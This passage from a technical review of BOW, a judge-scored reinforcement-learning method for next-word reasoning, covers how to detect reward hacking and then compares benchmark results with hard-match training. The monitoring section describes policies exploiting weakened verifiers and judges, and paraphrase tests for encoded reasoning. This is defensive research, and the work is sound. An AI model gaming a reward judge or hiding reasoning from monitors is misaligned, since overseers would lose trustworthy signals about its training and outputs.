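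Simple statistics such as trace length can miss exploitation. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) gives an example from tasks with an exact checker. A model trained for 150 steps against a deliberately weakened checker, while the exact checker scored every trace. By the end, the weakened checker's reward was 0.940, but the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. With the exact checker as the reward, the true score rose to 0.871. The length of the traces looked normal throughout, but the number of citations in them revealed the problem by diverging from all the other runs within the first third of training.

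### Checking the traces

The most useful check is a second judge, from another model family, whose scores never affect the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three strong models from different companies and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. The panel applies the same criteria as the training judge, so a growing gap between their scores suggests that the model being trained is exploiting the training judge.

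For BOW, the second judge can read the same traces with the same prompt and return its own probability for the gold word. Trends matter more than the probabilities themselves, which are not directly comparable because one judge may be more confident in general and may split the gold word into different tokens. If the training judge's average log-probability for the gold word keeps rising while the second judge's stalls or falls, something is wrong. It also helps to check how often the two judges agree on the best trace in a group.

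Agreement between the judges doesn't prove quality, as the misleading refusals showed. The larger model in that experiment was not fully independent, because the training judge had learned from its ratings and reasoning. A second judge for BOW should have as little in common with the first as possible.

Altering the traces can reveal what the judge responds to. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, propose measuring how the probability of a model's answer changes after an alteration. For a paraphrase, their score is

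(ln p_new − ln p_old) / −(ln p_new + ln p_old)

A score near 0 means that the exact wording doesn't matter, and a strongly negative one suggests a code. The score picked out models deliberately trained to write in code. On one of the three tasks, the signal was strongest early in training and faded later, so a single test at the end could miss it. These codes were artificial, so the test provides little evidence about how often codes arise naturally.

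The formula has a flaw when the probability is high. A fall from 0.8 to 0.3 gives −0.69, while a trivial fall from 0.999 to 0.99 gives −0.82. For BOW, the plain difference in log-probability is a better measure. With the judge's probability for the gold word, three alterations are useful:

- Paraphrase the trace with another model. The probability should hardly change.
- Exchange traces between contexts. The probability should fall sharply, because a trace about thunderstorms should not help with a lunch of fruit. If it doesn't fall, the judge is responding to the general form of the traces.
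- Delete the named candidates and leave the rest. If the probability collapses, the description contributed little beyond the names.

None of these checks replaces reading examples. Liu, Yu and colleagues discovered the misleading refusals by reading about 100 examples, after two strong models had rated them highly. For BOW, a person can do the judge's task by reading a trace without its context and guessing the next word. Comparing the person's guesses with the judge's shows whether the trace informs a reader. Some of these traces should be chosen at random, and others because the two judges disagree most on them.

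### What to log

Group-relative advantages always average zero, so they can't be used to measure progress. A better measure is the judge's score on new traces, generated at every checkpoint for the same few hundred held-out contexts. The log should contain the judge's original probabilities at a temperature of 1, so that checkpoints remain comparable if the reward changes later.

| Signal | Warning sign | Likely problem |
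|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the judge's prediction, from the trace and from the context | The first falls far below the second, with no gain in accuracy | Traces commit to a favorite word |
| Spread of the judge reward and of the BOW-Reg penalty within groups | The penalty varies more than the reward | The penalty's weight is too high |
| Spread of rewards within groups, by trace length | It falls as traces get longer | Rewards are converging |
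| Share of groups with five equal rewards | It rises | The cutoff is too strict or the contexts are too hard |
| Trace length, and its correlation with reward within groups | A steady trend in length, with a correlation of the same sign | Traces are shrinking or padding |
| Second judge's log-probability for the gold word | It stalls or falls while the training judge's rises | The policy is exploiting the judge |
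| Change in log-probability after a paraphrase | It becomes more negative | The judge depends on exact wording, possibly a code |
| Human guesses from the trace alone | They get worse while the reward rises | The traces no longer inform a reader |

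## What the experiments show against hard-match training

Models trained with BOW scored higher on general reasoning benchmarks than models trained with hard-match rewards, mostly because hard-match training made the models worse. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one pass through the roughly 45,000 selected words, with five traces per context. They tested the models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks covering common sense, science, general knowledge and harder reasoning. Each model reasoned step by step, answered every question ten times, and got credit if its most frequent answer was right.

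The hard-match baseline used the same training words. So did the information-gain baseline, the simplified version of RLP in which the scorer sees both the context and the trace. The averages over the ten benchmarks are:

| Average accuracy (%) | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 69.7 | 67.1 |
| Hard match | 66.4 | 61.5 |
| Information gain | 69.6 | 66.9 |
| BOW-Core | 69.7 | 68.2 |
| BOW-Reg | 70.8 | 67.4 |

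On Qwen, BOW-Core averages 3.4 points higher than hard matching, but 3.3 of those points come from hard matching falling below the untrained model. BOW-Core's average is about the same as the untrained model's. On Llama, BOW-Core leads by 6.8 points, and hard matching's decline accounts for 5.6 of them.

The gains over the untrained models are small enough to be chance. The largest is BOW-Reg's 1.2 points on Qwen, and more than half of that comes from WinoGrande. The average gain on the other nine benchmarks is 0.6 points. Its 1.3-point gain on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, is six more correct answers. Adding the penalty raised Qwen's score by 1.1 points and lowered Llama's by 0.8, which suggests that differences of about a point mean little. Shen and colleagues report no repeated seeds or error bars, so the variation between runs is unknown. The declines from hard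 matching are several times larger and appear on both models, so they are probably real.

Two other baselines used imitation instead of reinforcement learning, so they are less informative about the choice of reward. One trained the models to imitate short thoughts that GPT-4o had written after being shown the correct next word. The other applied ordinary next-token training to the selected words, and its averages fell to 62.6% for Qwen and 36.4% for Llama.

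### Why hard matching lowered the scores

Hard-match training lowered scores on all ten benchmarks for both models. The largest drops were on MMLU-Pro, from 58.5% to 46.2% for Qwen and from 50.5% to 38.6% for Llama. Scores on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell by only 0.2 points for Qwen and 1.4 points for Llama.

Some of the decline may come from the format of the answers. Hard-match training teaches the model to end with a boxed word, but the benchmarks require the letter of an option. Llama's score on GPQA fell from 32.1% to 22.3%, which is 12 questions below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Chance could explain that gap, but a score so close to guessing fits a model that often gives no usable answer at least as well as one that has forgotten its science. After ordinary next-token training, Llama scored 9.6% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions,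 and Shen and colleagues found that it had started to repeat itself instead of answering. Counting the responses without a valid letter would show how much of the decline under hard matching has a similar cause. The benchmarks score the most frequent of ten answers, so only frequent failures would matter.

Another possibility is that the policy learned to reason too briefly. Guessing the next word of a story may take only a few sentences, but many MMLU-Pro questions need a longer calculation. This would explain why PIQA hardly changed, though measuring the length of the benchmark answers would be a better test.

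Hard matching doesn't always do this kind of damage. Reinforcement Pre-Training raised Dong and colleagues' model from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro and from 36.1% to 39.0% on SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate disciplines. Both studies used GRPO with a learning rate of one millionth and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so these settings can't explain the contrast. But Dong and colleagues started with a 14-billion-parameter model that already reasoned at length, allowed it up to 8,192 tokens per response and trained it on mathematics. They also generated about two million responses, roughly nine times as many as BOW's data would produce in one epoch with five responses per prompt.

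The hard-match runs by Hatamizadeh and colleagues didn't cause a clear decline either. Their untrained Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 36.0% on mathematics and 34.5% on science. Hard-match training raised these scores to 47.5% and 35.9% with one training set, and left them almost unchanged at 36.7% and 34.4% with the other. A base model has had no instruction tuning, so it has fewer abilities that further training could damage. Still, these results make it likely that the decline in the BOW experiments came from that particular recipe, and a better hard-match baseline might have closed most of the gap.

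### Choosing the next word

Hard matching does much better on a test closer to its training task. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4.5 turn benchmark questions into unfinished sentences with a choice of final words. One question, about where to find a shark before its capture, became "Before being caught, a shark naturally lives in the", with "hall", "bay", "museum", "business" and "desert" as the options. The policy writes a trace, and the option with the highest probability after that trace counts as its answer.

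The latest version of the paper covers five tasks. The first version, from June 2025, also included TruthfulQA, where hard matching beat BOW-Reg by 2.6 points on Qwen and 6.7 on Llama. The averages with and without it are:

| Next-word accuracy (%) | Qwen, five tasks | Qwen, with TruthfulQA | Llama, five tasks | Llama, with TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 73.8 | 72.1 | 70.5 | 68.7 |
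| Hard match | 78.6 | 76.9 | 75.3 | 75.1 |
| BOW-Core | 75.7 | 75.0 | 73.1 | 73.3 |
| BOW-Reg | 77.7 | 75.7 | 76.6 | 75.1 |

Hard matching beats BOW-Core on both models, with or without TruthfulQA. This counts against the idea that a soft reward teaches next-word reasoning better. More than half of BOW-Core's deficit on the five tasks comes from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, where it scored 54.8% with Qwen and 50.5% with Llama, little better than guessing. The untrained models scored 50.9% and 54.2%.

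BOW-Reg performs about as well as hard matching. It scores higher in seven of the ten comparisons on the five tasks, including both on common-sense questions, by 4.4 and 5.6 points. Hard matching scores higher in both comparisons on WinoGrande, by 8.1 and 5.4 points. Including TruthfulQA removes BOW-Reg's lead on Llama.

The scoring differs between the methods, though. For BOW, the judge scores the options using the trace but not the sentence. For hard matching, Shen and colleagues remove the boxed word and score the options as continuations of the reasoning before it. If the hard-match policy does this scoring itself, with the sentence still in its context, it has an advantage unrelated to the quality of its trace. The comparison would be fairer if the same judge scored every trace without the sentence, or if every policy scored its own options.

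Hard-match training raised both models' scores on the five tasks by 4.8 points over the untrained versions, but their general reasoning scores fell. The models therefore seem to have learned the training task at the expense of other abilities.

### Ambiguity tests and human raters

Shen and colleagues use two ambiguity tests and a study with human raters to measure whether a policy keeps several possibilities open, which is the main purpose of a neutral trace. None of the benchmarks above measures this.

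The first test, SharedRef, comes from *It Depends* (2025). Each passage introduces three things, such as a helicopter, an owl and a drum, and a question then refers to one of them only as "it". If the question is "Why can it fly?", common sense rules out the drum but not the helicopter or the owl. A good reply allows for both, and a judge model grades whether the reply is correct.

In the second test, HoWN-Simple, a model must give a simple definition of an English word with several unrelated meanings, and the prompt doesn't hint that the word has more than one. One measure is the share of the word's broad dictionary senses that the reply covers. Another is how often a reply gives a single definition and no helpful sign that others exist.

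These tests suit BOW's purpose better than questions with one right option, but they cover only cases where breadth is appropriate. A model could therefore do well by always listing every plausible reading, even when the context settles the matter. *It Depends* also includes ClearRef, a set whose items each have one plausible referent and one implausible one. Testing on both sets would show whether a policy responds to ambiguity or lists several readings regardless.

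For the human study, GPT-4.5 produced 150 contexts in which several words look plausible at first but closer reasoning leaves only one or a few. Raters saw each context with four traces in random order, one from each version of Qwen. They picked the trace with the most comprehensive reasoning and the one that best described the word they themselves expected:

| How often raters chose the trace (%) | Comprehensive reasoning | Expected word |
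|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48 | 69 |
| Hard match | 25 | 67 |
| BOW-Core | 52 | 81 |
| BOW-Reg | 83 | 41 |

Raters could declare ties and often did. The columns add up to 208% and 258%, so raters chose more than two of the four traces on average. BOW-Reg's 83% therefore includes many contexts where another trace tied with it.

BOW-Reg clearly beats hard matching on comprehensiveness, but part of the difference may come from the prompts, since a policy told to pick one word will naturally discuss fewer alternatives. Shen and colleagues could have checked this with little extra work by having raters judge traces the untrained model wrote under the hard-match prompt. BOW-Core's four-point lead over the untrained model is too small to be strong evidence of a real difference with 150 contexts.

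The second column may be the better measure of reasoning, because these contexts were meant to leave few good candidates. BOW-Core does best there, while BOW-Reg falls well behind hard matching. The unfinished sentence "Under IFRS 15, revenue is recognized when control", about an accounting standard, shows why. The hard-match trace gives "transfers" as its boxed answer, and BOW-Core's ends with "Output: transfers". BOW-Reg's trace predicts "nouns, verbs, or phrases" related to the criteria for recognizing revenue, which is broader but less useful to someone who knows the standard. BOW-Core's trace is almost as definite as the hard-match one, as the theory of linear rewards would predict.

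### Training cost

Training Qwen for one epoch on four H200 GPUs took about 6 hours with hard matching, 9 with BOW-Core and 12 with BOW-Reg, or about 24, 36 and 48 GPU-hours. Shen and colleagues attribute the extra time to running the judge and, for BOW-Reg, also to computing the judge's prediction from the context. Longer traces may also have contributed, since BOW's traces in the thunderstorm example are much longer than the hard-match trace.

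BOW-Reg's extra GPU time looks avoidable. The training stories have at most 2,048 tokens, so one judge pass over each of the 45,000 contexts covers at most 92 million tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion operations per token, or 1.5 × 10¹⁸ in total, which should take an H200 roughly an hour. Most of the additional 12 GPU-hours must therefore come from something else, perhaps longer traces or inefficient code. Since the judge never changes, a team could store its predictions and reuse them in every later run.

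With BOW-Core's budget, hard-match training could use about seven traces per context instead of five. At a hit rate of 5%, the share of groups in which every trace misses would fall from 77% to 70%. The extra traces might help a little, but if hard-match training is damaging the model, more of it could do more damage.

A more detailed reward can lose its advantage once the extra computation it needs is counted. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a reward that scores the steps of a mathematical solution in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* It cuts the solution at five points, samples four continuations from each, and counts how many reach the right answer. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, this reward scored 1.5 points higher than training that only marked answers right or wrong, after the same number of updates. It scored 7.8 points lower with equal training time and 14.3 points lower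 with equal numbers of generated tokens, because the continuations used 91% of the tokens.

BOW's judge generates no text, so it adds much less compute. The comparison with hard matching would probably have the same result at equal compute, at least for this baseline. It is more relevant to compare BOW's compute with that of the untrained model, which needs no training and scored about as well.

### The missing control

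The comparison can't show whether the soft reward itself helps, because BOW and hard matching also differ in which model predicts the word, whether that model sees the context, and the prompt. Hard matching also trains the answer as well as the trace.

Separating the form of the reward from the way the methods predict the word gives four combinations, of which Shen and colleagues ran two:

| | Reward of 0 or 1 | Probability as the reward |
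|---|---|---|
| Policy predicts the word and sees the context | Hard-match baseline | Not run |
| Judge predicts the word from the trace alone | Not run | BOW-Core |

The most useful missing run, at the bottom left, would keep BOW's policy prompt, judge and hidden context, but give a reward of 1 if the gold token is the judge's most probable token and 0 otherwise. For the trace about the dizzy marathon runner, the reward would be 1 if the gold word were "water" and 0 if it were "juice", even though the trace names both. The temperature and the top-100 cutoff would have no effect, because neither changes which token ranks first.

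If this control scored as well as BOW-Core, the graded reward would not be the reason for BOW's advantage, and the judge or the prompt would be more likely explanations. If it scored only as well as hard matching, the graded reward would explain most of the advantage. The control would take about as much compute as BOW-Core because it needs the same judge pass.

The hard-match control would differ from the soft reward in more than the amount of noise, because it gives no extra reward for raising the gold token's probability once that token ranks first. To test noise alone, one could sample a token from the judge's distribution and give a reward of 1 if it matches the gold token and 0 otherwise, which on average equals the soft reward. Both runs should use a temperature of 1, because at a temperature of 5 the sampled token would almost never match.

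The run at the top right would keep the hard-match policy and its prompt, but reward each trace with the policy's own probability for the gold token. Kwiatkowski and colleagues made nearly this comparison on mathematics problems and found little difference in accuracy. The information-gain baseline is also close to this combination, although it uses a logarithm and a frozen copy of the starting policy. It beat hard matching by 3.2 points on Qwen and 5.4 on Llama, nearly as much as BOW-Core's 3.4 and 6.8. Most of the damage therefore seems avoidable without hiding the context or using a separate judge. The benefit could come from the graded reward, or from not training the policy to give a one-word answer. Viteri and colleagues varied access to the context separately, but in question answering and without a hard-match version.

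The softer rewards that Dong and colleagues tried don't fill the gap either. The paper gives no figures for these rewards, and the partial credit for a wrong token depends only on how probable the model found it. Suppose the gold word is "pears", and all five predictions are wrong. Three are "apples", to which the model gives a probability of 0.4, and two are "bananas", at 0.1. The advantages are then about 0.82 for each "apples" trace and −1.22 for each "bananas" trace. The update makes "apples" more likely only because the model already preferred it.

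Another version avoids this by giving partial credit only in groups with at least one correct prediction. When all five are wrong, every trace gets the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from the group. The first version reinforces confident mistakes but still did about as well as the strict rule, so Dong and colleagues' results may be insensitive to such changes in the reward.

Repeating the runs with different seeds matters as much as adding the missing control. Singh and colleagues used 60 paired seeds to measure a 0.8-point gain from choosing better training questions, and found that ordinary GRPO came within half a point of that result when its learning rate was doubled. BOW's gains over the untrained models are similar in size. Sixty seeds would need too much compute here, but five for each of the four combinations would take roughly 600 GPU-hours. That should be enough to explain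 a gap of three to seven points, though perhaps not to confirm a one-point gain over no training.

A first step that takes less compute would be to calculate both judge rewards for the same traces before training. If the five traces in most groups get identical scores under the 0-or-1 rule but clearly different probabilities, the graded reward has a real chance of helping. If the 0-or-1 rule already separates the traces in most groups, the graded reward has less to add.
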